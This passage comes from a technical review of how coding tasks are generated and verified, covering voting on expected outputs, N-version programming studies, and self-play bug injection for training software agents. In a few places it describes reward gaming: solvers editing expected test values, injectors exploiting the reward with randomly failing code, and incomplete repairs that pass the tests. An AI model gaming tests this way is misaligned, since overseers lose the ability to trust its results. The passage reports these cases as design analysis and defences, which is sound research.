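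The researchers manually checked 150 synthetic tasks and found errors in 12.7% of them. This rate isn't directly comparable with 5.27%, which is a share of tests rather than tasks. The 12.7% also includes empty outputs, which the researchers later filtered out. If the 94% share of empty outputs refers to tasks, 18 of the 19 faulty tasks had empty outputs, and filtering would leave 132 tasks, one of them faulty.

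One error in 132 appears better than the TACO result, but it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The reviewers could also easily have missed errors, because they had no trusted tests to rely on and the tasks were hard. A classifier placed about 90% of a sample of the generated tasks at Codeforces ratings of 2400 to 2600, which is difficult even for strong contestants.

Agreement also seems to have been much weaker on synthetic tasks. The program the researchers selected from R1's attempts matched every voted output on only 23.7% of these tasks, and on 30% it matched fewer than two-fifths of the outputs. On TACO, 85% of the selected programs passed every trusted test. (The paper lists the same figures elsewhere as R1's results from single attempts, so it is unclear whether they describe selected programs or single attempts.) A program can match the vote and still be wrong,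 but the selected program disagrees with the vote so often on synthetic tasks that the vote is less reliable there than on TACO. The 5.27% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for model-written problems.

### Training on the results of a vote

Launer and colleagues tested using a vote to supply the reward. They first had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 64 programs for each problem in a recent version of LiveCodeBench, and ran them on the benchmark's inputs without using its outputs. A random program was correct 30.8% of the time, and the one that agreed most with the others was correct 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 was correct on 48.9% of problems, so voting achieved more than half the improvement possible from choosing among them.

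They then trained the model, giving a reward of 1 for matching all the voted outputs and 0 otherwise. With 128 programs per problem during training, the results were:

| | Before training | Outputs of the most typical program | Vote on each input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One program | 30.8% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Chosen by vote from 64 | 41.2% | 40.5% | 38.9% |
| At least one of 64 correct | 48.9% | 45.0% | 46.6% |

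The two ways of voting gave similar results. With both, the model became more likely to write a correct program on its first attempt, but solved fewer problems when it had 64 attempts. The researchers attribute the decline to wrong solutions that agreed with each other, earned rewards and so became more common. Most of the margins of error are about four points, so the declines could be due to chance.

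In a separate run that trained on half the problems and tested on the other half, the score rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, a gain that is also within the margin of error. The experiments suggest that training on votes can teach a small model to give its usual answer more reliably, but they don't show that it learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Agreement depends on the inputs

A vote also needs inputs on which the programs' outputs differ. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for such inputs. Given a problem and two programs, it runs code to see how the programs behave, then writes a generator for a valid input on which their outputs differ.

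In one example, the task is to repeatedly remove neighbouring pairs from a list and maximise the sum of the differences within the pairs. Two programs that had passed all of a benchmark's tests disagreed on the list [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96], where one returned 159 and the other 167. The correct answer is 159, from removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79. The program that returned 167 had paired numbers that never become neighbours.

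The researchers used such inputs to choose among 64 programs written by Qwen3-30B. On USA Computing Olympiad problems, a program picked at random was correct 62.8% of the time, one chosen by a vote on randomly generated inputs 70.2%, and one chosen by a vote on the trained model's inputs 74.5%. Each vote used 512 inputs, so the difference between the two votes came from the choice of inputs.

Ma and colleagues also used agreement to filter tests when they built the training data for this model. If a contest problem had no available tests, a model wrote inputs and the system ran several supposedly correct solutions on them. It kept an input only if a large fraction of the solutions gave the same output. Most of these solutions came from contest sites, and people wrote some of the others, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement among programs that one model wrote from an untested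 statement.

### Which valid problems does the filter discard?

Ma and colleagues note that weak agreement often indicates a problem with several valid outputs. Suppose a task asks for two positions whose numbers add up to 5 in the list [1, 4, 2, 3]. Positions 0 and 1 are right, and so are positions 2 and 3. If correct programs split evenly between the two pairs, the filter discards the input. If 80% of them search from the left, the input passes, the first pair becomes the only expected output, and solvers that return the second pair are wrongly failed.

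Systems can keep these problems by using a checking program, or checker, instead of a single expected output. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides custom checkers for them. Zhou and colleagues have a model write three candidate checkers and 40 test cases, each with an input, a plausible output and the verdict it should receive. They keep the checker that agrees with the most verdicts. But a model also writes those verdicts, so the chosen checker can still reflect a misreading of which outputs are valid.

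Agreement filters also remove hard problems. *rStar-Coder* normally keeps a problem only if at least 60% of the programs agree, or 10 of 16. For problems based on Codeforces problems rated above 1600, it lowers the threshold to 40%, or 7 of 16. The following table assumes that the programs are independent and that the wrong ones never agree with each other.

| Chance that each program is right | Kept at 60% | Kept at 40% |
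| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 23% | 77% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 18% |

The lower threshold keeps more hard problems, but seven programs can then set the expected outputs even if the other nine disagree.

The researchers started with about 1.57 million synthetic problems and kept 380,560, or 24%. Difficulty doesn't fully explain which ones they kept. They kept 34% of the problems based on the USA Computing Olympiad and only 7% of those based on the International Olympiad in Informatics, but they also kept only 7% of those based on LeetCode, which are generally easier. Unclear input and output formats may explain some of the losses, as they did for the faulty tasks in *X-Coder*.

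### Misreadings that pass the filter

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* that, if a task has one correct output per input, the chance that two random programs disagree is at most twice the chance that a single random program is wrong. The error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, but the inequality sets no upper limit on it.

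One study had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two basic Python benchmarks, MBPP among them, and compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 inputs. The outputs disagreed on about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. On MBPP tasks where all the outputs agreed, they were still wrong 19% of the time, compared with 30% over all tasks. Some of these errors may come from reasonable readings of MBPP's short descriptions that differ from the benchmark's own.

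Filtering by agreement can even increase the share of wrong tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and 16 programs for each:

- On 600 easy tasks, 90% of programs are right.
- On 350 hard tasks, 30% are right and the rest all give different outputs.
- On 50 tasks, 90% of programs share a misreading.

Taking the most common output without a filter gives wrong results on about 59 tasks, or 5.9%. A 60% threshold keeps nearly all the easy tasks, two or three of the hard ones, and all 50 misread ones, so the results are wrong on 7.7% of the remaining tasks. The filter would help more if errors on hard tasks often matched.

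Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, studied the errors that remain when many programs agree. They grouped 100 programs per LiveCodeBench problem by their outputs and accepted an answer only if the largest group was big enough. Always using the largest group solved 51% of the problems. A size threshold that limited errors to 2% reduced this to 36.8%, and one that allowed no errors reduced it to 15.6%. They chose the thresholds on the same problems, so the error rates would probably be higher on new problems.

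On HumanEval, four tasks had high agreement on a wrong program, and the researchers traced all four to misreadings of the task statement. One task is to sort whole numbers by the sum of their digits. The benchmark treats only the first digit of a negative number as negative, so −12 has a sum of −1 + 2 = 1, but a programmer could reasonably use 3 or −3. After the researchers clarified each task's statement, the model solved all four with high agreement.

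## How often do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

A vote among several programs is less reliable when the programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Engineers measured these shared failures in the 1980s because some aircraft and railway systems relied on several programs written to do the same job.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, N teams separately write a program from the same specification. The system runs all N versions on each input and uses the output that most of them return. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap to write, and people have started experimenting with the idea again.

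If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, a majority of them fail on only about 3 inputs in a million, by the same calculation as for voted outputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) described several uses of separately written programs. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, for example, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Some engineers also wanted to test software by running pairs of programs, as with the pseudo-oracle described earlier, and accepting any output that both produced. Like a vote on expected outputs, this assumes that separately written programs rarely produce the same wrong output.

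### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 student programmers, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California at Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and returns 241 true-or-false values.

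Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had undergone several million tests in an earlier experiment. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%.

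To test for independence, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If the programs fail independently, the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails on a given input are:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability of a common failure is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. If K is the number of common failures in n tests, the test statistic is:

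z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The researchers found 1,255 common failures, which gave a z of 100.51. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. The z value implies that only about 126 common failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, so the observed number was about ten times as high. Five or more programs failed together on 119 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs.

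All the common faults found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

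About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that this is because some parts of a problem are harder than others, or because compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, filtering reference programs with a few easy tests would also raise the proportion of remaining mistakes that are shared.

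### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students objected to the experiment. They blamed its casual development process and said a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They cited a later project at their own university, UCLA, in which six programs had 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

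In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently, because different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment that one of the critics had worked on, which used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

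Knight and Leveson counted a three-program vote as failed whenever two programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. One critic objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no result has also failed. That is true of a flight computer, but a system that writes tests can discard an input without a majority and lose little, so the objection matters more for expected outputs than it did for missiles. When the output is a single true-or-false value, two wrong programs have to agree, and the distinction disappears. The researchers repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 true-or-false values in the output, and the results didn't change.

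The two sides also disagreed about how detailed a specification should be. UCLA's was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which Knight and Leveson said had made the programs nearly identical in design. Their own specification was much shorter and left the methods to the programmers. A detailed task statement leaves less room for misreading, but any mistake in the method it prescribes ends up in every program.

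Voting still helped in the original experiment. Single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and votes of three failed on about 40. The published failure counts imply that votes of three would have failed on only about one per million if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence can greatly overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method doesn't work.

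### Why do programs fail together if their authors never talk?

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that common failures are to be expected even when the programmers work completely separately. They imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and define θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this the difficulty of the input. The derivation has four steps:

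1. A randomly chosen program fails on input x with probability θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, this is E[θ].
2. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because for a fixed input, one program's failure reveals nothing about the other's.
3. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is E[θ²].
4. By the definition of variance, E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term, E[θ]², is the probability that both programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so in that case the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

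Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. One program then fails 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5% of the time, fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. If the first program has failed, the input must be hard, so the second has a 50% chance of failing as well.

Taking a majority vote of three programs doesn't help here. On half of the hard inputs, at least two of the three fail, so the vote is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the same as a single program.

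Voting helps more when only a small minority of programs fail on any one input. In an illustration by Eckhardt and Lee, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and a single program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. A vote of five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, but would reduce them more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

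These are averages over many possible programs, so two particular programs may never fail on the same input. Measuring θ(x) for a new task requires first writing many programs for it.

### Deliberately different methods

The result changes if the programs come from different methods. In Littlewood and Miller (1989), *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, each method has its own difficulty function, because inputs that are hard for programmers using one method may be easy for those using another. For methods A and B, the probability that both programs fail is:

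E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs hard under one tend to be easy under the other. Suppose half of the programs from each method fail on 2% of inputs, as before, but the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap. A program from A and a program from B then never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If the two sets share half of their inputs, the programs fail together 0.25% of the time, which is 25 times the rate under independence.

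Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that if method B's programs are much less reliable than method A's, two programs from A may fail together less often than one from each. When three programs vote, using different methods can increase failures even if the methods are equally reliable on average.

The obvious ways to vary how models write programs are to change the model, the programming language or the prompt. Two studies from 2026 measured how much these changes help.

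### The missile problem, written by coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers used the original specification, five agent systems (including Claude Code and Cursor), 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 acceptance tests. The researchers ran these 48 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference implementation.

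Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. The other 21 had 429 common failures, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently (z = 29.20). This comparison understates the overlap, because most of the 115.36 comes from pairs that include the worst program, which failed 10,469 times. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, there were 419 common failures, compared with an expected 4.91.

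The researchers then tried every possible vote of three:

| | Single programs | Votes of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No failures | 27 of 48 (56%) | 11,844 of 17,296 (68%) |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting removed two-thirds of the failures on average. Most of the 11,844 triples without failures were easy cases, since 10,296 of them contain at least two programs that never failed, and those two would always win the vote. Of the 7,000 triples with fewer than two such programs, 1,548 (22%) had no failures.

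The most failures by any three-program vote, 419, is also the number of common failures within each of the three languages. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two others both failed on another ten. Those 18 programs would cause 5,406 triples to fail and the other two would cause 46, which accounts for all 5,452 triples with failures. On the 419 inputs, a single program was wrong 37.5% of the time and a vote of three was wrong 31%.

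Nearly all the common failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

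The specification was ambiguous about two other conditions, which compare an angle with a threshold near 180 degrees. A program can measure either the angle itself or 360 degrees minus the angle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results in borderline cases because the specification requires a comparison with limited precision. The reference implementation used one method and some Gemini programs used the other.

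A similar problem appeared in 1986, when four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' limited knowledge of numerical analysis and believed that none of the common faults came from the specification. Ron and colleagues blame the specification in the newer case. In both experiments, the checking program's method determined which borderline answers counted as wrong.

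The circle mistake accounts for 419 of the 429 common failures. The requirement that the points fit inside a circle is clear but easy to implement incorrectly, so Ron and colleagues seem to go too far when they trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification.

The experiment covers a single problem, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language. The specification is also decades old, so the models may have seen it or solutions to it in training.

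### Twelve models and 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) selected 224 contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages under three styles of prompt, with five attempts for each combination, giving up to 900 programs per problem. Human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs for ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases per problem. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

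The programs were compared in pairs. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they should share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. For example, if each fails three of ten tests, they should share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The pair's score is the number of standard deviations by which its shared failures exceed that average, so a pair that shares all three failures scores (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. Independent programs would score 0 on average.

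The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and on edge cases 71.8% did. The calculation treats all tests as equally difficult, so some of the excess reflects the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, though that variation still reduces the benefit of voting.

The study counts a vote as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (The starting value is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures, which suggest that about 68% of the retained programs passed every test.) To judge these gains, the researchers divided them by the gains that independent failures would have produced:

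| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain with three | With five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| From the same model | 27% | 24% |
| In the same language | 37% | 37% |
| From the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Using several models clearly helped most. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly mattered, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

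The choice of models also made a large difference. Votes that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least overlap in failures, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs. But a mixture isn't always better than its best member. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. If one model is clearly better than the rest, it may therefore produce better expected outputs alone than a vote that includes weaker models. The models in the study were mostly small or old by current standards, and the failures of newer models may overlap more or less.

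Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions, although the task depended on how values were arranged in the grid.

On another problem, 254 programs timed out on large inputs because they used a slow method where a single calculation was enough. Four models wrote 209 of them. Such failures do less harm when a system votes on expected outputs, because a program that times out returns no output and so adds no vote for a wrong answer.

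The researchers chose contest problems partly because their precise statements allow only one correct behaviour. Ambiguity therefore can't explain much of the overlap in failures, and tasks with vaguer statements would probably produce more overlap.

### How does this affect voted expected outputs?

The best number of programs for a vote depends on the mix of individual slips and shared misreadings. Suppose 10% of programs slip on each of one group of inputs, which makes up 4% of the total. On another 1% of inputs, 60% of programs share a misreading. If failing programs always return the same wrong output, the expected outputs are wrong this often:

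| Programs in the vote | Wrong because of slips | Wrong because of the misreading | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.60% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 0.65% | 0.76% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.68% | 0.72% |
| 9 | under 0.01% | 0.73% | 0.74% |
| Very many | 0% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

Adding programs to the vote soon removes the slips, but it also makes the misreading more certain to decide the result. In this example, a vote of five programs works best, and a very large vote is no better than one program. Eckhardt and Lee show that, as the number of programs grows, the vote's error rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all possible programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail.

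A large vote can correct a common mistake if most of the programs don't make it. The circle mistake affected 18 of 48 programs, so a vote of all 48 would have been right on the 419 inputs by 30 to 18. If one model usually makes the mistake, a vote among only that model's programs is less likely to have a correct majority.

A system could also treat a 30–18 split as a reason to check the relevant part of the statement. Ron and colleagues propose research on using shared failures to automatically find and clarify ambiguous passages.

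An error in the task statement may not make the programs disagree. Some researchers in the 1980s tried to avoid this problem by giving programmers three specifications in different languages. But one person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax. Three wordings of a task by the same proposer would have the same problem.

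## What changes when an existing repository serves as the reference?

Writing more programs from the same statement can't correct an error in that statement. Some systems avoid this problem by using a working, human-written repository (a project's code, tests and history) as the reference. A model breaks the code, and a solver then tries to repair it. The repair succeeds if the resulting code passes tests that the original passed.

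The original code is the reference program, and the proposer writes only the bug. Undoing the bug is always a valid repair, so every task has at least one solution. Feathers's reason for preserving old behaviour with regression tests also applies better here than to a program a model has just written, because people may depend on the existing software.

### Self-play SWE-RL

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both proposer and solver in this way. They call the proposer the bug-injection agent, or injector. It receives a repository with its dependencies already installed, but no information about which tests exist or how to run them.

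After exploring the repository, the injector submits a bug artifact of five files. Two are patches, which list lines to add to or remove from existing files.

| File | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Test script | The commands that run the chosen tests |
| List of test files | The files to restore before grading |
| Test parser | A program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures |
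| Bug patch | The changes that break the code |
| Test-weakening patch | Changes that delete or loosen tests so that they no longer catch the bug |

The system then runs seven consistency checks:

1. The listed test files exist in the original repository and include every file that the weakening patch changes.
2. The parser converts the test output into a result for each test.
3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
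4. The bug patch changes enough files.
5. Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
6. Some of those failing tests pass again after the weakening patch.
7. Each file in the bug patch contributes to the bug.

For the seventh check, which Wei and colleagues call inverse mutation testing, the system starts from the fully broken code and restores one changed file at a time. Each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. This excludes files that the injector changed only to meet the required file count. It also rejects some real bugs, because when changes in two files each break the same test on their own, restoring just one leaves the test failing.

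### One bug from start to finish

Suppose a small text library has two files, `tokens.py` and `stats.py`:

```python
# tokens.py
def split_words(text):
    return text.lower().split()

# stats.py
def count_words(text):
    return len(set(split_words(text)))

def average_length(text):
    words = split_words(text)
    if not words:
        return 0
    return sum(len(w) for w in words) / len(words)
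```

The developers also wrote two tests:

```python
def test_count_words():
    assert count_words("a cat and a dog") == 4
    assert count_words("The cat saw the dog") == 4

def test_average_length():
    assert average_length("one two") == 3
    assert average_length("") == 0
```

The injector removes `.lower()` from `tokens.py` and the check for empty text from `stats.py`. Now `count_words` returns 5 for "The cat saw the dog", and `average_length` divides by zero on empty text, so both tests fail. Restoring `tokens.py` alone fixes the first test, and restoring `stats.py` alone fixes the second, so the bug passes the seventh check.

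The weakening patch deletes the second assertion from each test. Both tests then pass on the broken code, as if the developers had missed the bug. The system also deletes the repository's history so the solver can't look up the original lines there.

Instead of a prose description, the solver receives the weakening patch in reverse. For the first test, it looks like this:

```diff
 def test_count_words():
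     assert count_words("a cat and a dog") == 4
+    assert count_words("The cat saw the dog") == 4
```

A fixed message states that these test changes are improvements, that the current code fails them, and that the solver should fix the code. The expected value, 4, comes from the developers' test. In the earlier version of this task, a model-written program supplied the wrong value, 5.

To grade a repair, the system applies it to the broken code, restores the listed test files from the original repository, and runs the test script. A solver that changes the expected value to 5 gains nothing, because the restoration undoes the edit. Files that aren't on the list stay as the solver left them.

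If the solver fixes the capitals but not the empty text, the attempt fails. The system can then turn the half-repaired code into a new task with the same tests, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. They stop at the second order to avoid bugs that overlap with existing ones.

### Rewards and results

The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s, typically over eight attempts:

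- −1 if the artifact fails a consistency check
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward for a bug is therefore 0.775 if the solver fixes it once in eight attempts, 0.1 if it does so four times, and −0.575 if it does so seven times. This reward penalises tasks that are always or never solved, whereas *Absolute Zero* gives them 0. Wei and colleagues also analyse how an injector could exploit the reward, for instance by planting code that fails at random.

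Self-play training started from a version of Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter model, that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Training raised the share of problems the model solved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real, engineer-reviewed GitHub issues, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public tasks of the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The standard error on Verified is about two points, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. Both benchmarks describe problems in prose, although self-play had specified them only through test changes.

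Self-play also scored higher throughout training than a baseline that used the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests from people. Wei and colleagues conclude that self-generated tasks provide a richer training signal. Their evidence comes from one base model, and they could not continue to a larger scale because training was unstable and the model eventually produced gibberish.

Two other groups ran the method as a baseline for their own systems and found smaller gains. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model, and *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter model.

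| Experiment | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | +10.4 | +7.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues, three rounds | 42.6 → 47.0 | 17.2 → 20.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | Not tested | 27.7 → 29.1 |

The last gain, 1.4 points, is about one standard deviation across evaluation seeds. Xiao and colleagues continued for two more rounds, and the Verified score levelled off at 48.0%. Neither group matched the original training set-up, in which a standard run used 512 GPUs, so these results don't contradict the original ones. But they suggest that the gain depends heavily on the model and the scale of training.

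### Which parts of the training mattered?

Wei and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a model to introduce bugs. Asking only for a bug worked worst, because the model tended to make one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better, because the solver had to work out what was missing. The best method alternated between removing code and undoing past changes from the repository's history.

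The solve rate mattered much less. When the injector's reward depended only on the consistency checks, the final scores were nearly the same. Wei and colleagues suspect that the injector can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. This fits the earlier finding that most of *Absolute Zero*'s gain came from training the solver.

Training both roles was still better than training either alone. A model trained only to inject bugs got worse at solving issues. A model trained only to repair bugs, using ones saved from earlier self-play runs, improved less than the full system, which kept producing new bugs as the model changed.

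### SWE-smith and BugPilot

Two earlier systems also break working repositories, but they keep the bug generator fixed and use successful repairs by a stronger model as training examples. They also need more preparation. In *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), an agent installed each repository, and a person then checked the instructions and confirmed that more than 80% of the existing tests passed. In *Self-play SWE-RL*, the injector does this work, but the repository must still contain tests.

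SWE-smith produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories for about $1,360. It keeps any code change that makes at least one passing test fail. The table below shows four ways of making these changes. The last column gives the SWE-bench Verified score of a small model trained on equal numbers of successful repairs from each source.

| How the bug is made | Changes that break a test | Score after training |
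| --- | --- | --- |
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 8.8% |
| A program alters the code by fixed rules | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past pull request | 33.8% | 9.2% |

The scores have margins of error of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the last three methods are indistinguishable. A fifth method combines bugs that have already broken tests, and 96.9% of its combinations break at least one test.

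*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) reused the same 128 repositories but asked an agent to add a new feature without breaking existing ones. If an existing test then failed, it kept the result as a bug. These accidental bugs involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 in SWE-smith. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of them and 65.9% of SWE-smith's.

Sonwane and colleagues then further trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,200 successful repairs from different sources. Training on accidental bugs raised its Verified score from 49.9% to 51.9%, training on SWE-smith bugs raised it to 50.5%, and training on bugs an agent inserted on purpose left it unchanged. The differences are small, but all three studies found that directly asking a model for a bug produced the worst training data.

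An apparent accidental bug may be an intended change. For example, a new feature can break an old test by deliberately making a function accept input that it used to reject. The instruction to preserve existing behaviour makes this less likely, but the failing test doesn't show whether the change was a mistake or intended. A solver could also pass the test by deleting the new feature.

### Newer ways to choose and check bugs

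Later systems try to make the bugs more realistic. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reversed 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 repositories and trained a small model to turn correct files into faulty ones. Three engineers compared the generated bugs with real ones and judged which they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the generated bug in 55.9% of cases, and in 61.2% when the model first described the bug in words.

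The bugs were also hard to repair. GPT-5.4-mini solved 16.8% of the tasks in the second group, compared with 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified. But a low solve rate isn't necessarily a sign of quality, because a solver also fails when the description omits something the tests require.

*SWE-Hub* (2026) points out that trivial changes, such as reversing a comparison, pass the usual validity checks, so it adds an agent that creates faults spanning several parts of a system. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) first maps which functions the tests exercise and then breaks only those. This produced about 140,000 candidate bugs from 77 repositories.

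Other systems add checks that the original seven lack. Xiao and colleagues run the tests repeatedly to exclude unstable results. Liang and colleagues require a second set of tests to keep passing after the bug is introduced, to limit how much the bug breaks.

Valid tasks can still be useless for training. In a diagnostic experiment by Liang and colleagues, the solver made a group of four attempts at each bug. All four attempts failed in 47 of the 63 groups and all four succeeded in three, so 50 groups provided no training signal from comparing attempts. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. Training on solutions like these from the stronger model, and then on tasks with mixed results, raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%.

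Correct grading doesn't keep the bugs realistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), a model broke reference solutions to short programming tasks and then repaired them. It got better at repairing model-written bugs but eventually got worse at repairing human-written ones. Mixing in 900 example bugs and rewarding similarity to them raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play.

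### What if the original code is wrong?

A human-written repository can contain the same kinds of mistakes as a model-written program. Suppose the text library's developers had forgotten about capitals and written a test that expects 5 for "The cat saw the dog". If the injector made that test fail, the solver would have to restore the faulty behaviour to earn its reward.

A fault in the repository doesn't affect the grade if no test covers the faulty behaviour. Most faults in a repository are probably untested, since developers tend to fix the ones that tests reveal.

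Like the test generators described earlier, *Self-play SWE-RL* keeps only tests that pass on the original code, so it discards evidence that the reference is wrong. Wei and colleagues tell the injector to leave out failing tests because the failure may come from an unstable test or a faulty installation.

To measure how often tests enforce mistakes, reviewers would have to find out what the developers intended. The available audits instead check whether the tests in benchmarks built from real repairs fit the task description and catch wrong repairs. Their error rates are therefore only a rough guide to those for tasks with injected bugs.

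### Incomplete repairs that pass

In the text library, a solver could leave `split_words` broken and convert the text to lower case inside `count_words`. Both tests would pass. But if another part of the library also relied on `split_words` to ignore capitals, that part would still be broken.

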